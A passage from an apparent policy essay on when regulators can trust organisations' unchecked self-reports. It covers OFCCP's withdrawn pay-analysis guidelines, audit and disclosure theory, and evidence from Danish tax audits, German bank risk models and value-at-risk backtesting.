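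Cost can explain why a contractor would not adopt the guidelines at all. Suppose that meeting them costs an establishment $20,000 a year more than a simpler analysis. If OFCCP evaluates an establishment once in 50 years, as GAO later estimated, the establishment would spend $1 million for each pay review it avoided. But cost is a poor explanation for contractors that followed the guidelines privately and did not claim the exemption when OFCCP evaluated them, because they had already paid for the analysis. They presumably objected to disclosure.

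Contractors had reason to be wary. OFCCP itself warned in 2006 that employers could be sued from either side. In *Cullen v. Indiana University*, a female professor suing for discrimination relied partly on the university's own pay study. In *Rudebusch v. Hughes*, a male professor sued over raises that his university had given to women and minorities after a study. OFCCP said it had tried to make its method sound enough to survive in court, but it could not promise that a judge would accept it.

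Even if the few contractors that took the exemption had all paid fairly, that would not have shown that other contractors' analyses were reliable. A contractor could do its analysis through a lawyer and see the result before deciding whether to waive privilege and disclose it. Contractors with good results had the most to gain from disclosure, and one that found a pay gap could certify instead and hope that OFCCP's own review would miss it.

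### Why OFCCP withdrew the offer

President Obama set up a National Equal Pay Task Force in 2010, and OFCCP's director, who was a member, promised to review the agency's approach to pay. OFCCP withdrew the guidelines on 28 February 2013 and explained its reasons in *Interpreting Nondiscrimination Requirements of Executive Order 11246* (2013). It also withdrew a companion document, the Standards, which had limited its own investigators by generally requiring them to find a statistically significant pay gap among narrowly defined groups of employees, using multiple regression, and to support it with anecdotal evidence from individuals.

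OFCCP's most important objection was that the exemption obliged it to accept any analysis that reasonably met the guidelines. It "would seemingly have to consider the contractor in compliance" even if an equally reasonable analysis showed systemic discrimination. The guidelines let OFCCP reject an unreasonable choice of factors, and it had said in 2006 that it would not "simply defer" to the contractor's choice. But if two choices were reasonable and the contractor picked the one that showed no gap, OFCCP had agreed to accept it.

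OFCCP also thought that the recommended method tested for too narrow a kind of discrimination. Comparing people in similar jobs can show that an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same work. It is much less likely to show that the employer steers women into lower-paid jobs or blocks their promotion. The agency objected to setting the same numerical thresholds for every industry and workforce, and pointed out that it did not defer to contractors' analyses of hiring or promotion. The ACLU's *Comments in Support of OFCCP's Notice of Proposed Rescission* (2011) made similar criticisms and added that contractors could find the group-size requirements very hard to meet.

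The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, called the method "largely ineffective" at identifying discriminatory pay systems, but gave no figures. OFCCP did not name any contractor that had received the exemption while underpaying women or minorities. Few contractors took up the offer, so there may have been little evidence to find. The case against the exemption therefore depends mostly on whether reasonable analyses of the same payroll can produce conflicting results.

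### How the choice of method changes the answer

They can. For example, a hypothetical contractor employs 30 men (20 senior, 10 junior) and 30 women (10 senior, 20 junior). All senior employees earn $100,000 and all junior employees earn $80,000.

The men earn $93,333 on average and the women $86,667. The gap of $6,667 is 7.1% of the men's average and about 2.7 times its standard error, well above the level at which the guidelines required an investigation. But if the contractor compares men and women within each grade, senior and junior, the gap is zero in both.

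The guidelines required the second comparison if the senior and junior jobs carry different responsibilities. Each grade has 30 employees, including at least five men and five women, so both groups meet the minimum size, and together they cover the whole workforce. The contractor could disclose everything and receive the exemption.

Whether it deserves the exemption depends on how people became senior. If all 60 joined at the same time with equal qualifications and managers then favoured men for promotion, the difference in grade would itself be a result of discrimination, and controlling for grade would hide the effect on pay. If most of the women instead joined several years later and managers promoted everyone on the same terms, the fair comparison would be within grades, and the 7.1% gap would mostly reflect length of service.

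The payroll is identical in both cases. OFCCP could re-perform either calculation and get the contractor's answer, but it would have to look at the promotion records to know which calculation to believe. The guidelines only partly dealt with this problem. They told contractors to make sure that any factor under their control was free of discrimination, but allowed them to include it unless there was evidence of discrimination in it. A contractor that never examined its promotions would have no such evidence. The exemption covered only pay, so OFCCP could still have investigated promotions separately, but it would have needed some reason to suspect discrimination in them.

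A contractor can also make a gap disappear by dividing its workforce into small groups. Take another invented contractor, with ten groups of employees who do different jobs. Each group has 20 men and 10 women. In every group the women earn $3,000 less on average, and individual salaries have a standard deviation of $8,000 among both the men and the women. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error to give a number called *t*. For one group:

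standard error = $8,000 × √(1/20 + 1/10) ≈ $3,098

*t* = $3,000 / $3,098 ≈ 1.0

This is far below two, so the contractor can test all ten groups and report that it found no statistically significant gap. But it could also average the ten gaps, still comparing women only with men in their own group. The average gap is $3,000 again, but its standard error is smaller because it draws on all 300 employees:

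standard error = $3,098 / √10 ≈ $980

*t* = $3,000 / $980 ≈ 3.1

The contractor would now have to investigate. Both analyses use the same people, groups and pay gap. Differences between jobs cannot explain the second result, since it compares people's pay only within their own group. The 2006 guidelines seem to have allowed both methods, as a footnote mentions running regressions either group by group or in a pooled model that accounts for group membership.

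In real payrolls, though, the measured gap would vary from group to group by chance. If the true gap were $3,000 everywhere, a test of one group would reach the two-standard-error threshold only about 15% of the time, while the pooled test would reach it about 86% of the time. A contractor that ran ten separate tests would probably find at least one significant gap. It would then have to investigate that group but could leave the other nine alone. It might also reasonably suspect a false alarm, because a contractor with no true gaps would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant gap in ten tests.

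In its comments on the Standards, a women's rights group raised the problem of "underpowered" tests, which have little chance of detecting a real difference. OFCCP agreed that overly fragmented analyses make discrimination harder to detect, and cited court decisions to that effect.

But pooling isn't always better. If women earned $7,000 less than men in five of the groups and $7,000 more in the other five, *t* would be about 2.3 in every group, but the pooled gap would be zero. A contractor that reported only the pooled result would hide ten gaps it should have investigated. An investigator who suspects a company-wide policy has good reason to pool, while one who suspects particular managers should look at their departments separately. OFCCP's objection to the exemption is sound because the choice of method can matter more than whether the contractor carried it out correctly.

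### What the guidelines' defenders said

Of the 22 comments OFCCP received on the withdrawal, ten supported withdrawing both documents. Three opposed withdrawing the guidelines, and one wanted only part of them withdrawn. A consulting group called the guidelines "technically rigorous and sound in almost every regard". In the Center for Corporate Equality's survey, 84% of contractors said the guidelines made an audit fairer by standardising the process.

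Some defenders of the guidelines predicted that contractors would do less self-analysis without them. A contractors' organisation thought that losing the guidelines would discourage small and medium-sized employers, which could not afford experts, from analysing their pay at all. OFCCP answered that the regulation still required contractors to analyse their pay and that the agency would publish other guidance. The first point is weak, given how much trouble OFCCP had enforcing the requirement. But another business organisation thought the guidelines were the obstacle, since many of its members could not afford a sophisticated regression every year.

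One employers' association did not mind losing the exemption, but wanted to keep the recommended method as a "useful blueprint" for contractors and OFCCP. This would have met OFCCP's main objection, because the agency could have recommended a method without promising to accept the result. OFCCP rejected the idea because it thought the method was too narrow. It believed contractors had assumed that following the guidelines would protect them from any charge of pay discrimination, and so had little reason to look further.

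The defenders also argued that a contractor has a right to know the standard OFCCP will judge it by. From 2013 OFCCP chose its method case by case. Where the data allowed, it began with large groups of employees, controlled for job title or level if it thought this appropriate, and then examined smaller groups. Investigators could now look for kinds of discrimination the guidelines had missed, but they also gained much of the freedom that had made contractors' analyses hard to trust. If they ran 20 independent tests on a payroll with no discrimination, they could expect about one to show a statistically significant gap by chance. OFCCP said it would refine its first results and consider contractors' explanations before reaching a finding. That would make a false accusation less likely, but a contractor doing its yearly analysis could no longer know which comparison OFCCP would use.

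## When does audit theory say an unchecked report can be believed?

A contractor with a pay gap could report it, hide it, or avoid looking for it. Economists have modelled all three choices, mostly in pollution, crime and insurance. Their models give conditions under which a regulator can believe an unchecked report.

### The inspection inequality

Suppose an organisation gains *g* by shading its report, for instance by leaving out a pay gap that it would otherwise have to correct. An inspector visits with probability *p* and, during a visit, finds the fault with probability *d*, the detection probability. The organisation then pays a penalty *F*. If it cares only about money, it will report honestly when

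*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*

Let *g* be $1 million and *p* be 2%, about the share of establishments that GAO thought OFCCP evaluated each year. The penalty then has to be at least $50 million if inspectors always find the fault, and at least $500 million if they find it one time in ten.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed if inspectors visit 2% | Penalty needed if inspectors visit everyone |
|---|---|---|
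| 1 | $50 million | $1 million |
| 0.1 | $500 million | $10 million |
| 0.01 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| 0.001 | $50 billion | $1 billion |

A penalty that only takes back what the organisation gained (*F* = *g*) deters nobody unless inspection and detection are both certain. The conciliation agreements that ended most OFCCP cases probably imposed penalties not much larger than that.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School use a model of this kind in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), which starts from an older argument by the economist Gary Becker. Inspections cost money and fines do not, so a government can save by raising the fine and inspecting less, as long as the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection stays the same. The offender's wealth limits how far this can go. If an organisation can pay at most $200 million, the chance of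 catching it, *p* × *d*, must be at least 0.5% to offset a gain of $1 million. If inspectors visit 2% of organisations, they would need a one-in-four chance of finding the fault on each visit. If that chance is below one in 200, even inspecting every organisation would not be enough.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse an honest organisation. If they do so with probability *q*, an honest organisation also faces an expected penalty, so only the difference between *d* and *q* deters lying. With *d* at 10% and *q* at 5%, the penalty needed in the example doubles to $1 billion. If *d* and *q* are equal, no penalty deters lying. This matters for pay, where running many separate tests makes false alarms likely.

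Even when the inequality holds, the regulator has reason to believe only that the organisation reported what it found. The organisation may still have used a poor method and reached the wrong conclusion.

### Which reports need checking?

The inequality is the same for every report, but some reports are more suspicious than others. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor in a firm whose earnings only the firm can see, unless someone pays for an audit. If the two sides must decide in advance which reports lead to an audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum and is not audited. If it claims that it cannot pay, it is audited and the investor accepts less.

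A firm that reports good results has to pay in full, so it has no motive to exaggerate them. A firm that reports bad results is asking to pay less, and without an audit every firm would do so.

Townsend also showed that checking only some of the bad reports, at random, can be better still. Suppose a firm earns either $100 million or $40 million, and owes its investor $60 million in the first case and everything in the second. A firm that earned $100 million keeps $40 million if it is honest. If it claims to have earned $40 million, it keeps $60 million if it isn't audited and, under a harsh contract, nothing if it is. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, a lying firm keeps $40 million on average, no more than it keeps by being honest, so the investor can leave two-thirds of the bad reports unchecked and still believe them.

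This reasoning assumes that an audit reveals the truth, and in Townsend's model it makes the firm's earnings known "without error". If the auditor in the example recognised a false report only half the time, the investor would have to audit two bad reports in three. If the auditor recognised fewer than a third of false reports, even auditing every bad report would not be enough, and the contract would no longer work. The theory, which economists call costly state verification, therefore gives good reason to check only a few reports, but it does not justify accepting reports that nobody could check.

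Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar result for law enforcement. In their model, where violations differ in severity, the regulator should most often examine those who report no violation, less often those who admit a small one, and never those who admit the worst. Suppose the most a violator can pay is $10 million, and the fine is $1 million for admitting a serious violation and $400,000 for admitting a minor one. The regulator would then examine 10% of those who report nothing and about 6% of those who admit the minor violation.

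Both models imply that the regulator should check the claim that benefits whoever makes it, which here is a contractor's certification. Although a missing certificate is not quite a confession, OFCCP did nearly the opposite after 2022 when it selected contractors that had not certified their programmes.

### Claims an organisation can prove, and claims it cannot

An organisation can sometimes make its report believable without an audit by disclosing evidence that it could not have faked. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when such evidence can be disclosed, an audience can learn a lot even from those who disclose nothing.

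Suppose there are five equally common kinds of contractor, with pay gaps of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%. Each knows its gap and can prove it at no cost. If all of them kept quiet, the public would assume the average, 4%, so the contractors with gaps of 0% and 2% would do better to disclose. The average among the rest is then 6%, which gives the 4% contractors a reason to disclose. That leaves an average of 7%, so the 6% contractors disclose as well. Only the 8% contractors gain nothing by disclosing, so the public can infer that any contractor that stays silent has a gap of 8%.

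The argument holds only if the audience knows the contractor has done the analysis, disclosure places little burden on the contractor, and the contractor has no innocent reason to stay silent. Privilege gave contractors such a reason. A contractor with no gap might withhold its study because its lawyer told it to, so OFCCP could infer little from a refusal.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel examined the opposite case, in which the speaker can claim anything without penalty and the audience cannot check. Economists call this "cheap talk". How much the audience can learn depends on how closely the two sides' interests match.

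Suppose a plant's safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a regulator wants to permit a level of output equal to it. The owner always wants 0.1 more. The regulator cannot believe an exact figure, because the owner would inflate it. The owner can credibly report only whether safety is above or below 0.3. The regulator then permits the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.65 if safety is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. An owner whose plant is at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so owners on either side of the line have no reason to lie. If the owner wanted 0.25 more, the regulator could learn nothing from the report.

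A contractor is in a worse position than the plant owner if it wants OFCCP to believe it has no gap, whether or not it has one. Every contractor would then make the same claim, so OFCCP could learn nothing from it.

A pay analysis contains both provable and unprovable claims. A contractor that hands over its payroll and its regression proves that the calculation gives the reported result on those data, but not that its promotions were fair or that it didn't run five other regressions first. The contractor with ten small groups could prove that no single group showed a significant gap and omit the pooled test that did. If OFCCP had required every contractor to also show the pooled result, omitting it would have been as revealing as silence is in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

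### Paying less for a confession

A regulator can also reduce the penalty for people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell propose that these people pay a fixed sum and not be examined. If the sum equals the penalty they could expect by keeping quiet, *p* × *d* × *F*, they lose nothing by confessing. Deterrence does not change because the expected penalty for a violation is the same as before, but the regulator no longer has to examine the people who confess.

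With a 2% chance of inspection, certain detection and a $50 million penalty, the regulator can charge at most $1 million for a confessed violation. If inspectors find only one fault in ten, the maximum falls to $100,000, because that is what a violator who keeps quiet expects to pay. This discount lowers *g*, the gain from hiding the violation, in the inequality. A regulator with poor inspectors can therefore still get honest reports, but an organisation that gains $500,000 from a violation will commit it, confess and pay the $100,000. As *d* approaches zero, the regulator can get confessions only by charging almost nothing for them.

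Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons people may not confess in practice. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate the risk of getting caught. A firm may not know that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. Some violators know their own violation would be especially hard to find.

Violators have less reason to report violations that inspectors would struggle to find, which is a serious problem for a regulator trying to learn about hidden faults. Suppose two violators each face a 2% chance of inspection and a $50 million penalty if caught. An inspection would detect the first one's violation 80% of the time and the second one's 5% of the time, so the expected penalty for keeping quiet is $800,000 for the first and $50,000 for the second. If the penalty for a self-reported violation is $400,000, only the first will come forward, and the regulator will learn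 of the violation that an inspection would probably have found.

*Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of US environmental policy, concludes that self-policing lowers inspection costs but cannot eliminate them, because the regulator still needs a credible threat.

### When penalties discourage looking

The violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model mostly know what they have done. An organisation required to analyse itself may not know whether it has committed a violation, and doing the analysis can make the organisation easier to catch.

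During a costly environmental review, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled at its Colorado brewery was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violations, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico 2000), the state would never have known about them if Coors had not looked.

In their model, a firm must investigate before it can fix a problem. Investigating creates documents and informs employees, so the regulator becomes more likely to learn of any problem the firm doesn't fix. In one example, the chance of detection is 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it has not.

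Suppose the problem causes $1 million of harm and would cost $600,000 to repair. With a fine of $3.33 million, a firm that has investigated faces an expected penalty of $1 million, so it will repair the problem. But a firm that never looks expects to pay only 15% of the fine, or $500,000. That is less than the cost of the repair, so the firm won't investigate even if investigating is free.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to impose a larger fine for an unrepaired problem on firms that had not investigated. If that fine were $6.67 million, a firm would expect to pay $1 million for an unrepaired problem whether or not it had investigated. The firm in the example would then investigate if doing so cost less than $400,000. However, a regulator usually cannot see whether a firm has made a serious effort to investigate.

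The regulator might be able to infer whether a firm investigated from how it caught the firm. Pfaff and Sanchirico suppose that a revealing internal document helps in 70% of the cases where the regulator catches a firm that investigated, but in only 20% of the cases where it catches one that did not. For $1 million of harm, the regulator could charge $1.33 million when it found such a document and $8 million when it did not. (The article puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and one-third.) The expected fine is then $1 million for both kinds of firm. Punishing knowledge is part of what makes ignorance attractive, which is a reason to charge a firm less when inspectors find an incriminating memo in its files, even though that seems perverse and criminal law usually does the reverse by punishing those who knew.

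Starting in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead lowered penalties for firms that found violations themselves, disclosed them promptly and corrected them. Industry wanted more protection, and *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes state laws that kept documents produced in regular self-audits out of court, as well as proposals to give immunity to firms that reported and corrected their violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico count 21 states with some form of audit privilege.

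Privilege and immunity affect the firm differently. If privilege worked perfectly, the chance of detection would stay at 15% whether or not the firm investigated, so the firm would no longer have to fear what it might find. But it still would not spend $600,000 on the repair, because with a fine of $3.33 million it would expect to pay only $500,000 for leaving the problem alone. The regulator would have to double the fine to change that.

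Under immunity, the regulator learns what privilege would let a firm keep secret, but immunity would not help in this example either. A firm that disclosed and repaired the problem would still pay $600,000, compared with $500,000 if it stayed ignorant. Immunity is more useful to a firm like Coors, which faced fines for past emissions that no repair could undo.

The regulator must also be able to verify a disclosure for it to count as evidence that the firm investigated. Pfaff and Sanchirico initially assume that a firm can report violations only if it has investigated, but they acknowledge that real firms could cheat. A firm might disclose minor violations to draw attention away from a severe one, or invent a moderate violation without investigating.

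### Enforced self-regulation

A regulator that has trouble seeing whether a firm has looked for problems might require the firm to employ people to look for them. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed the idea in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) and developed it with the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes a system in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves them or sends them back. The firm sets up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, and failing to do so is a crime. The state can prosecute a firm that breaks its own rules.

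The best argument for internal inspection is that insiders find more. At the Australian subsidiary of one American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. Insiders can also test specific suspicions. A quality manager who suspected that his laboratory staff were dismissing low test results as errors and recording the drug as full strength slipped in understrength samples to see whether they would report them. In another company, a medical director who suspected a scientist of running 10 trials and inventing the other 90 could check how many animals had been taken from the store.

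Ayres and Braithwaite accept that firms able to regulate themselves well may not want to, so the state keeps several substantial jobs.

The regulator has to judge the rules. US coal mines could already ask to replace a federal safety standard with their own equally safe method, and officials granted about 600 such requests in five years. Each took roughly three person-days to investigate and approve. At that rate, approving a separate method of analyzing pay for each of the 200,000 establishments under OFCCP would have taken its 433 compliance officers more than six years of full-time work. The real figure would be lower, since one method could cover many establishments.

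The state must also be willing to punish. A mine official at the Vanhoose Coal Company received a 60-day prison sentence for failing to follow a roof control plan that the Labor Department had approved, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. The state also needs its own inspectors to cover firms too small to have a compliance group and to keep compliance groups at other firms alert.

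The hardest job is auditing the compliance group. Its routine reports would stay confidential, because Ayres and Braithwaite fear that inspectors would otherwise write them for show. The regulator would learn of a problem only when managers rejected the group's advice. But a timid or careless group that never finds anything gives managers no advice to reject, so to the regulator the firm looks as if it has a clean record. The regulator therefore has to tell a good compliance group from a bad one. That may be easier than finding the violations itself, since it can look at the group's budget, its staff and whether it ever sets traps like the quality manager's. If the regulator still can't tell, it can't treat the group's silence as evidence that the firm is complying.

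Ayres and Braithwaite would also let public interest groups comment on the rules and, where feasible, join the inspections. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (2005), Braithwaite wants such groups to watch the regulators too.

### How the truth can come out without an inspection

The inspection model leaves out other ways a false report can be exposed. With a 2% chance of inspection, 10% detection and a $50 million penalty, a false report costs an organisation $100,000 on average and gains it $1 million. But if there is also a 1.8% chance that an employee, a journalist or a court exposes the lie, at the same cost to the organisation, the expected loss rises to $1 million, matching the gain. A weak regulator may therefore receive honest reports mainly because organisations fear exposure by others.

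Whistleblowers are the clearest example, because they know things that an inspector would never find. A contractor that has its analysts delete an awkward result must trust all of them to keep quiet. But Pfaff and Sanchirico list whistleblowing among the reasons a firm that investigates itself is easier to catch. The prospect of a whistleblower discourages firms from lying about an analysis, but also from doing one, or at least from showing it to many people.

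Professional norms can work even when nobody is likely to reveal a lie. A statistician may refuse to sign a misleading report because she thinks it wrong, or because she could lose her career over a lie that benefits only her employer. The model leaves out the first motive because it assumes that everyone lies when they gain from it. The second motive is weaker if the employer chooses and pays the professional, which is also the main worry about outside auditors. We need evidence from tax, banking and pollution control to judge how honestly people report without a serious threat of detection.

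Reputation and later liability work only if the truth eventually becomes visible. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish cases in which the authorities must examine someone to learn whether a violation happened from those in which they know about the harm and only need to find out who caused it. Oil spills are largely of the second kind. Under the US rules Ayres and Braithwaite describe, companies that handled oil had to write a spill-prevention plan and have an engineer certify it. The EPA reviewed the plan only if a spill occurred, and a company that had not followed its plan could face civil penalties of $5,000 a day. This is a sensible use of an unchecked report because, after a spill, the regulator knows where to look and has something to compare the plan with.

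But delay weakens the threat. At a discount rate of 8%, a $50 million judgment ten years away costs a company about $23 million today, and the managers who signed the report may have left by then. A pay gap also might not lead to a judgment at all. A woman who earns 8% less than comparable men may never see their salaries, and even if she suspects a gap, her employer holds the payroll records that would prove it.

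## Do self-reports hold up where checking is weak?

Everyone who pays tax gains by reporting less income, and a tax authority can thoroughly audit only a few people each year. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers to measure how many underreport their income. Officials thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and did not audit the other half. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

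Third parties also report much of the income on a tax return to the authority. Employers report wages, and banks report interest. The auditors found almost no evasion on this income, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as a plumber's earnings from private customers. The overall rate was modest because third parties report most income. For example, if they report 95 of every 100 kroner and people hide 40% of the rest, total evasion is only 2%. An official who saw only that total might conclude that taxpayers are honest by nature.

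People whose income only they report may differ from wage earners in other ways, since many are self-employed. Officials sent the letters at random, which removes much of this concern. Both a threat of audit and an audit the year before changed how much self-reported income people declared, but neither affected income that third parties reported. Kleven and colleagues conclude that a standard model of rational evasion can explain their results once it separates the two kinds of income. Higher marginal tax rates, which raise the gain from hiding each krone, also increased evasion, but much less than they increased legal avoidance.

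The auditors could count only the evasion they found. Cash leaves few traces, so the true rate on self-reported income was probably higher.

### German banks' estimates of default

A tax return mostly reports facts, but a bank's estimate of its own risk depends on the method the bank chooses. This makes the bank's estimate more like a pay analysis.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, the required amount depended on broad categories of loan. A bank could therefore earn more by choosing riskier loans within a category, without having to hold more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own models instead. The bank estimated each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the firm would fail to meet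 its debts within the next year, and a lower estimate reduced the capital required.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies 1,603 German banks. The 45 that chose to use models were the largest and held about half of the loans. They had to move all their portfolios to models, but supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years. In the meantime, each of these banks reported estimates both for loans whose capital requirement depended on those estimates and for loans whose requirement did not.

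Two of these banks might therefore lend to the same firm in the same year, and only one would gain from a low estimate. Both were estimating the firm's probability of default, which doesn't depend on the terms of the loan. Estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they counted towards capital requirements. At the median estimate of 0.38%, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

The banks' estimates looked worse when compared with actual default rates. Using those rates would have raised the capital required for their model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks' estimates for loans still waiting for approval did not have the same downward bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, so simple optimism does not seem to explain the low estimates.

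Before approving a model, supervisors required a bank to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and afterwards the bank had to validate it every year. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them. Annual validation also has little power when defaults are rare. A bank with 1,000 loans that estimates a 0.38% probability of default for each expects 3.8 defaults in a year. If the true probability is 0.51%, it should expect 5.1, but chance alone typically moves the number by about two in either direction, so a supervisor could not reject the model on that evidence. Across 50 such banks, the estimates would imply 190 defaults and the true probability about 255, while chance would typically move the total by only about 14, or somewhat more if a recession hit many borrowers together. A central bank that pools all the banks' reports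 can therefore detect a bias that it could not prove against any single bank.

The bias was larger where banks had more to gain, such as at those short of capital. It was also larger under the more advanced version of the system, in which banks estimated more of the inputs themselves. The results were weaker for the 0.1% of borrowing firms that had a rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to report a low figure when the supervisor had another one to compare it with. The evidence for this is limited because so few firms were rated, but it agrees with the Danish results.

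This could have happened without anyone lying. Banks did not cut their estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new system. The problem was concentrated in new lending. Estimates fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about one point in 2010. This may be because loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that are hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers. Banks could then have run the statistical model honestly on less candid information. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are judged by it.

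The study covers only exposures of at least €1.5 million and ends in 2012. Banks also had to start with portfolios whose models performed well and had plenty of data, so the order in which they moved portfolios was not random. That should have made the early model-based estimates better than the rest, so it probably did not cause the bias.

The reform also shifted lending towards banks that adopted models, which increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. The rule therefore favoured large banks that could afford the modelling, at the expense of smaller ones that could not use models to lower their capital requirements.

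### Testing a model without rerunning it

Banks also use models to measure the risk of the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

A regulator can test such a model without understanding it, using a method called backtesting. The bank states a loss figure before each trading day, and the regulator later counts the exceptions, which are days when the loss was larger. An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 days, about one trading year. The 1996 rules of the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, put a bank in the green zone for up to four exceptions, the yellow zone for five to nine and the red zone for ten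 or more.

How well this works depends on how badly the bank understates its risk. The figures in the table hold if daily profits are normally distributed and independent from one day to the next.

| Understatement of value-at-risk | Chance of an exception each day | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 12% | 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 19% | 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
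| 29% | 5% | Under 1% | 19% | 81% |

A bank that understates its risk by 29% will almost certainly leave the green zone within a year. One that understates it by 12% has a 44% chance of staying in, while a bank that reports its risk accurately has an 11% chance of leaving. This is impressive for a test that needs only two columns of numbers. OFCCP had no comparable test for pay because no daily event showed whether a contractor's analysis had been right.

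The penalty for exceptions is weaker, because the multiplier alone would reward understatement. Under the 1996 rules, the capital charge was roughly the bank's reported value-at-risk multiplied by 3 in the green zone, 3.4 to 3.85 in the yellow zone and 4 in the red zone. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million. If it reports this honestly, the expected charge after a year of backtesting is about $305 million, which includes the chance that bad luck raises the multiplier. If it reports $88 million, the expected charge falls to about $293 million, because the lower figure more than offsets the higher multiplier. If it reports $71 million, the expected charge is about $279 million. The bank also gets the lower charge immediately, whereas the multiplier rises only after exceptions have accumulated. The threat of intervention should stop a bank from going as low as $71 million, because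 supervisors presume a model in the red zone is faulty and can order the bank to fix it.

A bank short of capital has the most reason to underreport its risk, because doing so lowers its capital requirement now. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether such banks do this. They found substantially more exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the bank's own reported value-at-risk, in the quarter after a bank's equity had fallen. In their first draft (2014), a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many exceptions. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading operations.

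Bad luck might explain part of the pattern. Market turbulence may reduce a bank's equity and also cause exceptions, even if the bank's model was reasonable the month before. To address this, Begley and colleagues use a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and argue that the wish to save capital was a cause. This makes deliberate under-reporting more likely, although it does not rule out that models were also slow to adjust.

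Banks under-reported risk especially often when the whole financial system was at high risk. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) describes the reported risk measures as "least informative precisely during periods when accurate risk measurement is most important".

Backtesting also depends on who supplies the results. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks tested their models on profit figures that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading within the day, none of which value-at-risk is meant to cover. If a bank reports a value-at-risk of $10 million, its portfolio then falls by $11 million, and it earns $2 million in fees the same day, it records a loss of only $9 million and the day does not count as an exception. Frésard and Pérignon showed that this could lead a regulator to accept a bad model and could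 significantly reduce the capital a bank had to hold. The regulator therefore has to define which profits and losses count, even if it leaves the model to the bank.

### Events that occur once in decades

Backtesting works for trading because exceptions are common. The capital formula for loans is meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000, so a regulator would have to wait 2,500 years to expect 2.5 exceptions.

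A regulator needs about 300 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the annual risk is below 1%, because even at a 1% annual risk there is a 5% chance of going that long without one. Ten years without a disaster provide little evidence of safety, since they would occur 90% of the time if the risk were 1% a year and 60% of the time if it were 5%.

Watching 100 similar organisations for three years gives a regulator 300 years' worth of evidence only if their failures are independent, and bank regulators worry most about failures that happen together.

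The regulator can also test something that happens more often and should predict the disaster. Behn and colleagues checked individual defaults, which were common enough to count, instead of waiting for banks to collapse. But a bank might estimate individual defaults perfectly and still be badly wrong about how many of its borrowers would default at once. The regulator would then have confirmed only the less important part of the model.

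### A floor under the result

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much a bank could gain from using its own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which its capital requirement is based, must be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

In the inspection inequality, the floor reduces the gain from a false report, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter one. It also works when nobody can tell whether the model is right. However, it does not prevent moderate understatement. If an honest model would give the same €100 billion as the standard method, a bank could understate that figure by 17.5% and still be €10 billion above the floor. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans are much safer than the standard method assumes, which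 may then make riskier loans that need no more capital. Basel I had the same weakness, which the models were meant to fix.

The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025, and its legislation raises the floor to 72.5% in 2030. The United States has been slower to settle its version of the Basel reforms. Lawyers at Simpson Thacher reported on Columbia Law School's blog in April 2026 that the federal banking agencies had issued a new package of proposed capital rules on 19 March.

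### Planning laws and toxic releases

The banks used their analyses to set their own capital requirements. By contrast, in the early 1990s, 14 US states had toxic chemical planning laws like the one in Massachusetts, under which plants generally did not have to carry out their plans.

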